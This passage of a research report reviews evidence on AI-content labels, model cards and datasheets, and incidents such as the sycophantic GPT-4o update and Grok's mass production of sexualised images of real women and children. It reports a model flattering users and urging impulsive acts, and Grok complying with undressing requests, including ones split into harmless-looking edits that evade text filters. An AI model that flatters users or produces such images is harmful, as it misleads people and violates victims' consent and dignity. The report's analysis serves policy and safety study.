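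The plain "AI-generated" label had no clear effect on whether people said they would share the post. The estimated changes were 0.04 and 0.07 standard deviations, both too small to distinguish from zero. In the first experiment, all the labels that did not mention AI reduced people's stated intention to share.

Platforms mostly use wording close to "AI-generated", and they put it on harmless pictures as well as false ones. There is no good reason to discourage people from sharing a cartoon because AI drew it. A stronger label such as "misleading" seems better suited to stopping false pictures from spreading, but it is harder to automate because someone has to check the claim before a platform can fairly use it. Software can add "AI-generated" after reading a C2PA manifest.

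### Origin, truth and sharing

Three other papers show how the results vary with the type of content. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested labels on true and false news headlines, some written by humans and some by AI, with 4,976 people in the US and UK.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. *It Works When It Works* reports two online experiments with political images, some of which were made with AI.

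| Experiment | Belief about origin | Belief about truth | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wittenberg and colleagues, misleading AI images | The "AI-generated" label helped people understand how the image was made | Belief fell slightly | No clear change in intention to share |
| Altay and Gilardi, headlines | People assumed AI had done all the work | Perceived accuracy fell, even for true headlines | Willingness to share fell |
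| Gallegos and colleagues, policy arguments | 94.6% of those told AI wrote it believed this | No clear change in perceived accuracy | No clear change in intention to share |
| *It Works When It Works*, political images | People thought humans had played less part, even in images not made with AI | No change | No change in intended engagement |

In all four studies, the labels informed people about the content's origin or changed what they assumed about it. This is the narrow aim of provenance, and labels seem to achieve it when people see them. Their effects on people's judgements of truth and on their behaviour are much less consistent.

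Gallegos and colleagues found no clear evidence that an AI label makes policy arguments less persuasive, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes labels will protect people from AI propaganda. The arguments raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The difference between readers who saw the label and those who saw none was 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The label may have reduced the persuasive effect slightly, but probably by less than a fifth.

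However, the arguments relied on evidence and the researchers had corrected any factual errors, so readers could judge them on their merits, whoever wrote them. A photograph of a flood is itself the evidence, and it loses most of its value if AI made it. This difference could explain why labels lowered belief in Wittenberg's images but did not weaken the arguments. It can't explain the result in *It Works When It Works*, where labels on political images had no effect on whether viewers thought they were true.

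Findings on written persuasion are also mixed. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one experiment in which people found identical arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labelled as written by AI. In others, disclosure made little difference when AI had tailored the message to the reader's personality. The Debrief reports an experiment with science posts in the style of the Chinese network Weibo, in which AI labels made misinformation seem more credible. Some people may take "AI" as a sign of expertise, so a label may not always work as a warning.

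### Videos that influence people who know they are fake

Viewers can accept that a video is fake and still let it affect their opinion of the person in it. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) studied this in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants, who watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or moral wrongdoing and then judged whether that person was guilty. The supplement to *Seeing is Believing* describes the video used in the first two experiments, in which a fictional local politician called John Carter talks quietly in a bar.

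Many participants still relied on the confession after being warned that the video was fake. The samples were small, and judging a fictional stranger is an unusual task because participants know almost nothing about him beyond the video. Someone who has followed a real politician for years has other information to draw on.

*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports that deepfakes reduced support for the politicians they targeted, even among viewers who suspected the footage was false. Fact-checks did not fully repair the damage. Even a perfect label on every deepfake would therefore leave some of the harm to a candidate's reputation.

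### Engagement with labelled posts

People's stated intentions to share may differ from what they do. The closest evidence from a live platform is *Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2026), which analysed behaviour on TikTok after it introduced AI disclosures and also reported six experiments. Disclosure reduced engagement both on TikTok and in the experiments.

The TikTok analysis was not a randomised trial, so other differences between disclosed and undisclosed videos could have contributed to the fall. The experiments make it more likely that the disclosure itself was responsible. They also suggest that the fall occurred because viewers felt less of a personal bond with a creator who seemed to have put in less effort. Worries about manipulation did not explain the result, so fewer likes on labelled posts are not evidence that users have become harder to fool.

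Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* describes similar experiments by three of the school's researchers. Engagement fell when they labelled identical content "AI-generated", and fell less when they labelled it "AI-enhanced". These results appear to conflict with Wittenberg and colleagues' finding on sharing, possibly because the posts were different. People may share an alarming news picture regardless of who made it, while their engagement with a post from a favourite creator or a company may depend more on how they feel about the sender.

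The loss of engagement gives honest creators a reason to hide their use of AI. If Brindle's customers learn that labelled pictures get fewer likes, some will take a screenshot to remove the manifest before posting.

Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) measured demand for a newsletter instead of likes. They showed 2,870 UK adults the same news article with either a news agency photograph or a similar AI image. Some photographs had a credit and some AI images had a label. On average, the choice of image barely changed demand for the outlet's newsletter. But people who thought the image was AI-made were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, even when it was a real photograph.

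That gap is weaker evidence than the averages, because the researchers did not randomly assign people's beliefs. Someone who already distrusts an outlet may be quicker to suspect its pictures. The labels also did little to correct mistaken beliefs about origin, which conflicts with the more encouraging results in the table. When asked afterwards, participants remembered the picture's source poorly, so many may have paid little attention to the label.

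### Whether unlabelled pictures seem more authentic

Labels can also affect how viewers judge posts that don't have them. A viewer who knows that a network labels AI pictures may assume that an unlabelled one is a photograph, which researchers call the implied authenticity effect. The viewer may even assume that the picture's caption is true.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six of them with AI images. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI images had a label, either "AI-generated" or "misleading". Participants said whether they thought the events in each picture had really happened. Labels reduced the perceived authenticity of the labelled images by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised that of unlabelled images by about a fifth as much.

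Whether that gain matters depends on how many fakes go unlabelled. If a platform labelled a third of its fakes, it would leave two unlabelled for every labelled one, and their combined gain would cancel about 40% of the benefit. At five to one, the gain would cancel all of the benefit. This calculation is rough because the effect on unlabelled pictures probably depends on how many labels people see. Some extra belief in genuine photographs is an improvement.

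Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, directly tested how labels affect people's judgement of whether claims are true. They asked 1,354 people in the US and EU to judge 24 posts, split equally between true and false claims and between AI and human-made images. The control group saw no labels, another group saw correct labels, and the last group saw labels that were wrong a third of the time.

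Participants correctly rejected 84.9% of false claims when the AI image had a label and 82.1% when it did not, so the label helped slightly. But people in the groups with labels were less likely than the control group to believe true claims with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made images. Höltervennhoff and colleagues concluded that participants used the label as a shortcut to decide what was true, instead of thinking harder about the claim.

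Those side effects are worrying because much visual misinformation doesn't involve AI. Someone could post a real photograph of a flood from ten years ago and say it shows today's high street. The photograph would have no AI label, and viewers who rely on labels might find it more convincing for that reason. However, the researchers could not find enough real examples of true claims with AI images, so they had to rewrite captions to create them. The side effect on such claims may therefore be uncommon in news for now.

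The two effects of labels can also offset each other. In the second experiment in *It Works When It Works*, seeing labelled AI images made later unlabelled ones seem more authentic but also made people more sceptical in general, so the total effect was close to zero. Such an average can hide real changes, since trusting viewers might become more credulous while suspicious ones start to doubt genuine photographs.

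Evidence that labels cause general distrust is weaker. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labels did not change people's overall tendency to call claims false, but did slightly reduce their ability to tell true claims from false ones. On a standard measure where zero means guessing, the control group scored 0.47 and the groups shown labels scored 0.41.

People distrusted the labels. In the group that saw only correct labels, 67.3% said that some AI images had gone unlabelled. The question may have prompted that answer, but the result suggests that even a perfect labelling system would not convince everyone. Even so, about three quarters of participants who had seen labels wanted them on real social networks.

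### How many viewings a label can reach

All these experiments start with a label on the screen, but many deceptive pictures never get one. Suppose people view deceptive AI images 1,000 times, each image gets the same number of views, and three things are true:

- Half of the images come from tools that attach a mark.
- Platforms show a label on a third of those.
- Half of the viewers who could see a label notice it.

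A viewer would then notice a label in about 83 of the 1,000 viewings, or 8% (½ × ⅓ × ½). In the other 917, a label could not directly affect what the viewer believed.

All three figures are assumptions, though the middle one is close to a published estimate. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) found that 33% of deepfakes had a platform label. That figure covers deepfakes from all tools, so the rate for marked files alone is probably higher. If platforms labelled two thirds of marked images, viewers would notice a label in about 17% of viewings, double the original estimate. Labelling every marked image would raise this only to 25%, unless more tools attached marks or more viewers noticed the labels.

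Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labels raised correct judgements by 2.8 percentage points. That figure already includes participants who overlooked the labels, so it applies to all of the roughly 167 viewings in the original example with a label on screen. As a rough estimate, labels would prevent about five of the 179 or so mistakes that people would make in the full 1,000 viewings without any labels.

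The figure of five is not a forecast, because the participants knew they were looking for false claims and were probably more alert than someone casually scrolling. Stronger wording might also work better than a plain AI label, and the estimate leaves out any extra belief in the unlabelled fakes. Still, it shows why a statistically reliable effect in a survey can mean very little protection in practice.

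### What survey experiments leave out

Most of these experiments measured opinions within minutes. Wittenberg and colleagues gave participants a short distracting task before asking what they believed, and the labels still had an effect. That is better than asking immediately, but it doesn't show what people believe a week later, when they may remember the post and forget the label. Labels may also lose their effect as people see more of them, and researchers can't detect that by showing each participant one labelled post.

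Real feeds are also more distracting. Some of Wittenberg's participants said they had missed the label at first, even though they had only one post to look at. In a feed, the same label would appear among hundreds of posts, and viewers would see who shared the picture and what their friends thought of it. Wanting to protect a reputation or win an argument can also affect what people share, but survey participants have little reason to do either.

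A randomised test on a live network would solve some of these problems, but no published trial appears to have randomly assigned which users see AI labels. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) explains why outside researchers find such tests difficult. They can post, reply, send messages or buy advertisements, but they can't change the platform's systems and have little control over who sees their material. A researcher could post the same picture with and without a disclosure, but the platform's algorithm might show the two versions to different kinds of people.

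A social network could run the test itself by hiding AI labels from a random tenth of its users for a month. It could compare what each group shared and, several weeks later, ask a sample of each what they believed. The drawback is that some users would miss warnings that might have helped them.

Even that trial would measure harm poorly. To test whether labels prevent fraud, researchers would need to know how many people in each group lost money, and those losses might be too rare to compare or might happen away from the network. The trial would also miss the harm from images that hurt someone without deceiving anyone. None of the survey experiments measured money lost, votes changed or injuries avoided, so their small effects on belief can't be used to estimate how many people labels protect.

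## Whether documentation changes what developers and users do

When researchers added detailed cards to popular models, downloads rose sharply for one batch of models but did not rise for the other. In small studies, engineers who had a good document, or prompts for writing one, were somewhat more likely to raise ethical problems. Government buyers have found vendors' documents more useful for starting a conversation than for judging a product. None of these studies measured harm.

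### The Hugging Face download experiment

For their experiment in November 2022, Liang and colleagues looked for models from 2021 or 2022 that were among the 5,000 most downloaded on Hugging Face and had no card or one of at most 100 words. A team member who worked at Hugging Face wrote new cards for 42 of them. The cards averaged just under 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. The team uploaded 26 cards in the week of 7 November and 16 the week after, then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after.

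Downloads can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to cards, so the team also tracked 92 similar models that they left alone. They subtracted the change in downloads for these models from the change for the models with new cards, a method called difference in differences. Before this, they divided each model's downloads by its earlier average so that one very popular model could not dominate the result.

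As an invented example, suppose two models get new cards. One goes from 1,000 downloads a week to 1,100, a rise of 10%, and the other goes from 50 to 65, a rise of 30%. Their average rise is 20%. If downloads of the comparison models rose by 5% over the same weeks, the estimated effect of the cards is 15 percentage points:

(1.20 − 1.00) − (1.05 − 1.00) = 0.15

This is a good estimate only if both groups would have grown at the same rate without the cards.

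| Week of upload | Models given cards | Change in their downloads (95% confidence interval) | Change in comparison models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 November | 26 | +2.2% (−1.5% to +5.9%) | +2.4% (+0.5% to +4.4%) |
| 14 November | 16 | +29.0% (+10.6% to +47.5%) | No significant change (p = 0.30) |

The estimated effect for the first batch is −0.2 percentage points, effectively zero. For the second batch, the difference from the comparison models had a p-value of 0.01, so a gap that large would be unlikely if the cards had no effect.

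Chance is at least as plausible an explanation for the difference between the batches as the Thanksgiving holiday, which Liang and colleagues suggest may have hidden an effect in the first batch. Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, so it is a weak explanation for the difference. With only 16 models, an average rise of 29% could come from five models nearly doubling their downloads while the other 11 stayed flat.

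The team says it chose the comparison models at random, but doesn't say it chose the 42 models that got cards that way. If the 42 included more models that were already attracting interest, their downloads might have risen anyway. Three weeks is also too short to show whether a rise lasts. Liang and colleagues recommend larger, randomised studies. Until someone runs one, the fairest reading is that a detailed card may attract users to some models.

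Even a large and lasting rise in downloads would not show that cards reduce harm. A card can attract users by explaining how to run the model, even if nobody reads about its limitations. A clear card would help an open-weight model for undressing people in photographs spread. If a hospital rejected an unsuitable model after reading its card, the data would show only a lost download. Researchers would learn more by asking new users what they did with the model and whether the card had advised against it.

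### Prompts for the people who write cards

*Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a writing tool called DocML improves model cards. DocML works inside a notebook, a file where data scientists keep code and notes together. It lists the sections of a model card, explains what belongs in each, links to good examples, and warns about empty sections before export.

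Sixteen people with notebook experience were randomly assigned to work with or without the tool, eight in each group. All of them had already learned about model cards. They received a notebook and a poor model card, and had about 20 minutes for each of two tasks. In one, they chose between two models and completed the documentation. In the other, they built a new model and updated the card.

Three of the eight people with DocML added material on ethics, such as the model's use of race and ethnicity, and nobody without it did. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because a split of three to none would happen about one time in five even if the tool made no difference. One of the three also got access to the tool only at the end of the second task, because of a technical fault.

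DocML did not help people correct errors. The researchers had planted three inconsistencies between the card and the notebook, so each group of eight could have made 24 corrections. The group with the tool made nine and the group without it made ten. The tool was more useful for preventing new inconsistencies. In the first task, six of the eight people with the tool kept the notebook and card consistent, compared with two of the eight without it. Most of the people without it corrected the card but left the notebook unchanged.

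Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that an hour in a lab does not reproduce working conditions well. Someone with a deadline may ignore prompts that a volunteer reads carefully, but someone who uses the tool every day may get more out of it. The study also shows only what participants wrote about race, not whether any of them changed a model as a result.

### Engineers who read about their data

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, studied people who read documentation rather than those who write it. Boyd asked 23 machine learning engineers to plan a face recognition system for a chain of jewellery shops that wanted to spot repeat thieves and "suspicious behavior". The engineers received 171 photographs, mostly of white men. Eleven of them, chosen at random, also received a datasheet, which is similar to a model card but describes a set of training data.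 All the engineers thought aloud for about 25 minutes while they worked.

Ten of the 11 engineers given a datasheet opened it without encouragement, although its length put several off at first. Seven of the 11 raised an ethical problem unprompted, compared with four of the 12 who had no datasheet. With groups this small, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five.

The engineers' comments while reading are more persuasive than the count. One skipped through the sections on restrictions and confidentiality, saying they didn't matter for the task. The engineer then reached a question about whether anyone had analysed the effects on the people in the photographs, saw that the answer was no, and said, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable." All four engineers who considered replacing the photographs with a different dataset had the datasheet.

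The study took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when many people were already thinking about race and policing. Engineers might be slower to notice a less topical problem.

When Boyd asked the engineers directly at the end about ethical or legal issues, all but one could name at least one issue. A manager who asked the same question in a meeting might get much of the benefit of a datasheet without writing one, though the engineers would still need facts about the data to decide what to do.

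### Readers without technical training

In *Interactive Model Cards* (Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues, 2022), ten experts in machine learning, language processing and AI ethics looked at a standard card for a model that judges whether text is positive or negative. Six thought the card's language and layout suited engineers better than other readers, and all ten doubted that a non-expert would understand it or know how to act on it. One also wondered how many people would read it in advance while doing their jobs.

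The researchers then gave the standard card to 20 analysts who used such models at work but had no formal training in the field. Almost half could not correctly say what the model did, which would make it hard for them to recognize misuse. Three of those who answered correctly were unsure of their answer.

The analysts also tried an interactive card with plainer language, warnings, and a way to test their own sentences. Eighteen of the 20 found it easier to read and understand than the standard one. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the new card, because everyone had already studied the standard one and the researchers had designed the new one. But much of the benefit came from simple changes to wording and layout that any developer could copy.

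Neither version of the card helped much with ethical questions. Only four analysts said the interactive card's examples on sensitive topics could stimulate discussion, and one asked how anyone could know which uses were unintended. Two objected to more safety guidance because it might give readers a false sense of security.

### Government buyers and vendors' documents

Buyers have more power than most readers of documentation because they can refuse to buy. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions that American state and local governments give to companies selling them AI. More than 300 public bodies use the form. The researchers interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, and scored 39 completed forms.

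Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for. But 21 of the 39 forms contained no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a way of measuring performance but gave no number. One vendor answered the question about performance with a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time", which doesn't show whether the police reports are accurate.

The interviews help explain the gaps. Completed forms go into a searchable public registry, and some vendors treated them as advertising. Others feared that competitors would use public records requests to learn their methods. Many vendors had built their products on another company's model and didn't know what data had gone into it. Some buyers weren't asking for technical detail. A city finance specialist said, "I don't care about the programming", and wanted to know how the product would solve the problem.

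Agencies still found the forms useful as a basis for questions. If a vendor writes that it controls bias through "a mandatory human review process", an official can ask who the reviewers are and what they check. One official said a vendor had answered more openly because it trusted the agency not to use the form as a trap. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the form to start a conversation with the vendor and relying on audits, trials or tests to judge quality. They worked with the coalition of governments that created the form and recruited some participants from its members, so their participants may be keener on documentation than most buyers. The study did not measure whether any form changed a purchasing decision.

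Most system cards are PDFs or web pages that software can't easily process, according to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), so a company comparing dozens of commercial models has to do much of the work by hand. Companies that rely on the documents may also be misled, since Chae and colleagues cite research that found a significant gap between the performance providers claimed and what others got when they deployed the models.

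### A legal duty to provide model cards in health care

American health regulators have tried making model cards compulsory. A 2023 rule requires developers of certified health software to supply detailed information about any predictive tools in it, such as AI that helps doctors make decisions. The requirement took effect at the start of 2025, according to Healthcare Dive. In a letter about the rule, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compares these cards to nutrition labels.

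By the end of 2025, ASTP/ONC, the federal office responsible, had proposed removing the requirement entirely, in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The law firm Reed Smith reports two reasons in *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*: a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

Supporters of compulsory cards can't point to a demonstrated benefit, but that doesn't show the cards are useless. The requirement had been in force for only about a year, which is little time for hospitals to change how they choose software, let alone for researchers to measure the effect on patients. Regulators could have made the effect easier to measure by imposing the requirement earlier on some randomly chosen developers and comparing how hospitals used the two groups' products.

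### Whether writing the document disciplines its authors

Supporters of model cards hope that writing one will lead a team to find and fix its model's faults. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024) reviewed 37 proposed documentation formats and 22 publications with empirical findings. It calls this kind of argument compelling but finds limited evidence that documents or the process of writing them improve governance. It also describes engineers who, with or without documentation, struggled to turn ethical concerns into concrete plans.

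The opposing argument is that documentation becomes a formality, and the FactSheets support it. When governments asked vendors about their approach to responsible AI, many left the field blank, gave a broken link or said the work was "in progress", so the governments learned little.

Timing may explain much of the difference between these vendors and the DocML volunteers who wrote about race. The volunteers saw the prompts while building a model, when it was still easy to change, whereas the vendors filled in a form about a product they were already selling. A developer that starts its model card in the week before launch is in the same position as the vendors, and is likely to describe a weakness only if it is willing to delay the launch or defend the weakness in public.

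Vendors can answer "How do you measure performance?" in general terms, but a demand for specific error rates is harder to evade. Buyers could insist on figures by rejecting forms with no results. They would have to accept "we don't know" from vendors that rely on another company's model, but that is still useful for a buyer to learn.

Making a document public can also make it less candid, because vendors write with competitors in mind. The EU's AI Act avoids part of this problem by sending most documentation to regulators and business customers, but this keeps it from everyone else. Kuehnert and colleagues leave it to future research to determine whether the Act's requirements encourage or discourage openness.

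California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. This could make developers more careful, or lead them to promise less. Researchers can't tell which has happened from the published frameworks alone. They would need internal records from before and after the law took effect, showing which tests each company ran and which launches it delayed or changed as a result.

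## Incidents where the practices were present, late or absent

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o despite some testers' doubts, and withdrew it within days. Google, OpenAI and xAI released other models that year with a late model card or none, though no specific harm appears to have resulted from this. Around the start of 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok made millions of sexualised pictures. Labelling the pictures as AI-generated would have done little for the people shown, since anyone could already see that Grok had made them.

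### A warning that did not stop a release

An update to GPT-4o that reached users on 24 and 25 April 2025 made ChatGPT sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company had combined several training changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

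The update did well in automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's own experts who talked to the model said it felt slightly off. The experts were more concerned about its tone and style, and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its pre-release tests measured it.

OpenAI therefore had good scores but also vague doubts. It launched the model and later called this "the wrong call". The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked because it measured whether people liked the model. The new training reward had also favoured answers people liked, so the trial was unlikely to catch a fault that rewarding approval had helped to cause.

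By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see the problem. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then promised several changes:

- Problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, can block a launch even if the only evidence is testers' judgement.
- Pre-release tests will include sycophancy.
- Some updates will first go to volunteers who want to give feedback.
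- Announcements of small updates will explain known limitations.

The last promise addresses a gap in documentation. OpenAI published system cards for big launches, but it expected this update to be subtle, did not announce it in advance and put too little information in the release notes.

OpenAI has not said how often its testers' doubts about an update turn out to be justified, so it is hard to judge whether the company should have acted on them before this release. It had released five major updates of this kind since May 2024. If testers had found most of them slightly off, their doubts would have been a poor reason to stop this one.

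OpenAI's account also does not estimate how many people the update harmed. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. If the update had seriously harmed one in a million of them, that would be 500 people, and a small user trial would almost certainly have missed an effect that rare.

### Late and missing model cards

| Model | Launch | First card | Company's explanation |
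|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | Full report to follow general availability |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None planned | Not a frontier model |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Dated 20 August 2025 | No public explanation found |
| Grok 4.5 | 9 July 2026 | Dated 14 July 2026 | No public explanation found |

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it promoted as its most capable model yet, without a model card. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported that this apparently broke promises the company had made to the US government and at an international summit. Google told Fortune that the claim was "inaccurate". It publishes technical reports only for models that it considers past the experimental stage (Gülen, 2025), so people may already be using a model before its report appears.

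Google eventually published the six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), which Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology called "meager". The card promised further reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". By 9 May, Google had removed that sentence from the card's introduction, though this doesn't show that it had dropped its plans for the reports.

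OpenAI said it gave GPT-4.1 no card because it was "not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). This is a fair argument about catastrophic risks, which a model is less likely to increase if more capable ones are already available, but a poor one about ordinary faults. GPT-4.1 beat some of OpenAI's existing models at programming, and a company using it to write software would want to know its weaknesses whether or not it was the best model available. OpenAI later opened a web page for safety test results and said it would publish them more often, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*.

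xAI took longest. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted the missing card eight days after launch, and xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries a date six weeks after it. Microsoft, which sells access to Grok 4, did its own tests. In Microsoft's *Grok 4*, the company warns customers that the model was "less aligned" than others it had evaluated for the same service and scored lower on safety and jailbreak benchmarks. A large reseller can fill a gap in this way, but most customers can't.

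A year later, Forkast reported that Grok 4.5 had also launched without a model card. xAI published the *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) within a week. California's SB 53 was in force by then, but whether the delay violated the law depends on how much computing went into the model and whether xAI had published the required information elsewhere.

In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic material and called itself "MechaHitler". Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) dates the posts to the day before Grok 4 launched, so that model's missing card can't have caused them. There was a different gap in disclosure. According to Willison (2025), xAI blamed the posts on instructions that it had left out of the chatbot prompts it published. Willison also reports an objection from the programmer Ian Bicking, that a small change to a prompt would not push other companies' models so far.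 If Bicking is right, the model's training was at fault as well as the prompt.

To trace a harm to a missing card, someone would have to find a person hurt by a fault the card would have described, and a customer who would have read the description and acted on it. Customers who never saw a warning have no reason to report its absence, so such harms could go unnoticed. The companies may also have tested their models thoroughly without publishing the tests, in which case the public knew less but the models were no less safe.

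### Sexualised pictures made with Grok

In December 2025, xAI began letting users of the social network X publicly ask Grok's account to alter photographs. By the end of the month, users were asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs or put them in bikinis, and Grok was posting the results.

xAI had published documents about its safeguards. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), dated 17 November, describes filters for child sexual abuse material and a test in which the model answered 5% to 7% of requests that broke the company's policy. The card predates the editing feature, and each request in the test was a single message. It therefore gave little idea of what would happen when people could reply to a stranger's photograph.

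X had also written three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. None mentioned Grok, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok either as part of its own service or as a related system. The legal duty to assess risks did little good here because X left Grok out of its reports.

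#### The scale of the abuse

The best estimates come from two separate analyses. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, used AI models to classify 525,000 of the pictures and checked some by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, drew a random sample of 20,000. The Decoder reports the CCDH's totals in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

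| Estimate | Period | Pictures Grok posted | Sexualised pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | 4.4 million | At least 1.8 million, women only |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 4.6 million | About 3 million, adults and children |

The CCDH figure is higher partly because it includes men and children and covers two more days. It also counts anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. AFP pointed out that the group did not say how many of the pictures Grok made without the subject's consent. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) examined a third sample, of more than 20,000 pictures, and found people in minimal clothing in 53% of them. This is consistent with the other two samples.

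CCDH's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is less certain, because it is based on 101 pictures in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle overstates the finding by describing "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, because the figure is a central estimate and some of the pictures may not meet the legal definition.

#### What xAI and X did

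On 3 January, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted a post from Grok's account that admitted "lapses in safeguards". The company at first replied to journalists only with "legacy media lies", according to *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (Associated Press, 2026). X restricted image generation to paying users on 8 January, which greatly reduced the number of pictures. About a week later, it announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

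These limits did not cover Grok's own app or website. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that a Wired investigation had found dozens of sexual deepfakes still accessible on Grok.com. SpaceX, which was preparing to go public, estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million.

The abuse also continued on X, at a lower level. For *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou collected about two million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March. They used an AI model to screen the 50,041 in which Grok had made a picture they could still retrieve, and a person reviewed everything the model flagged. In 1,526 of them, or 3.05%, a user had asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok had complied. The share is 2.94% without the 57 conversations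 in which the user claimed to be the person in the photograph.

The fall from CCDH's 65% to about 3% probably overstates the improvement. CCDH counted every sexualised picture, while Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests for intimate pictures of real people.

Their examples show why testing only single forbidden requests can miss this abuse. Three quarters of the conversations combined two or more kinds of edit, such as a shorter hem and a different pose, and many of these edits would look harmless on their own. In 28% of cases, users asked for a specific costume, typically by attaching one picture of the woman and another of the outfit. A filter that read only the text could easily miss these requests.

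Nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases. Banning them might have prevented more abuse than labelling every picture, at least until they opened new accounts.

#### Harm with a known origin

Most of these pictures had near-perfect provenance because Grok's own account posted them in reply to a public request. That did not help the woman who wrote under one of them, "I didn't give you my permission". A victim's coworkers can know that a picture is fake and still pass it around. Fontana and colleagues cite interviews with 75 people in which victims of image-based sexual abuse, a wider category that includes real photographs, described isolation and ruptured relationships.

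Victims needed X to refuse the request or remove the result quickly. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Other images remained available at their direct web addresses after X had removed the posts. A watermark could help a platform find copies, but this would help victims only if the platform then deleted them.

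Provenance data could help more when people dispute whether a picture is real. To show convincingly that it helped, a case would need a record that survived and someone who changed a decision after checking it, such as an editor who dropped a fake or a court that accepted a genuine photograph. The Grok episode is not such a case, because hardly anyone disputed who had made the pictures.

#### The legal response

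Authorities in Britain, India, Malaysia and the US began investigating within weeks. The European Commission opened a formal case against X under the Digital Services Act in early 2026 and had not concluded it by 3 December. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed new rules or should have enforced its existing ones.

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of an identifiable person without explicit consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. Fines run up to €35 million or 7% of global turnover, whichever is higher. This is more than twice the maximum for failing to mark AI output. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that the ban covers systems sold for this purpose and those released without reasonable measures to prevent such output. Kitson's *EU ban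 on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of such measures.

This gives Brindle a much stronger reason to hire the researcher who found the retouching trick. The ban does not require red-teaming, but Brindle would struggle to show that its safeguards were reasonable if nobody had tried to get past them.

The AI Act ban may not cover many of the pictures that caused the outcry. For adults, it covers a person's "intimate parts" or "sexually explicit activities", according to the text quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). A fake picture of a real woman in a bikini might show neither.

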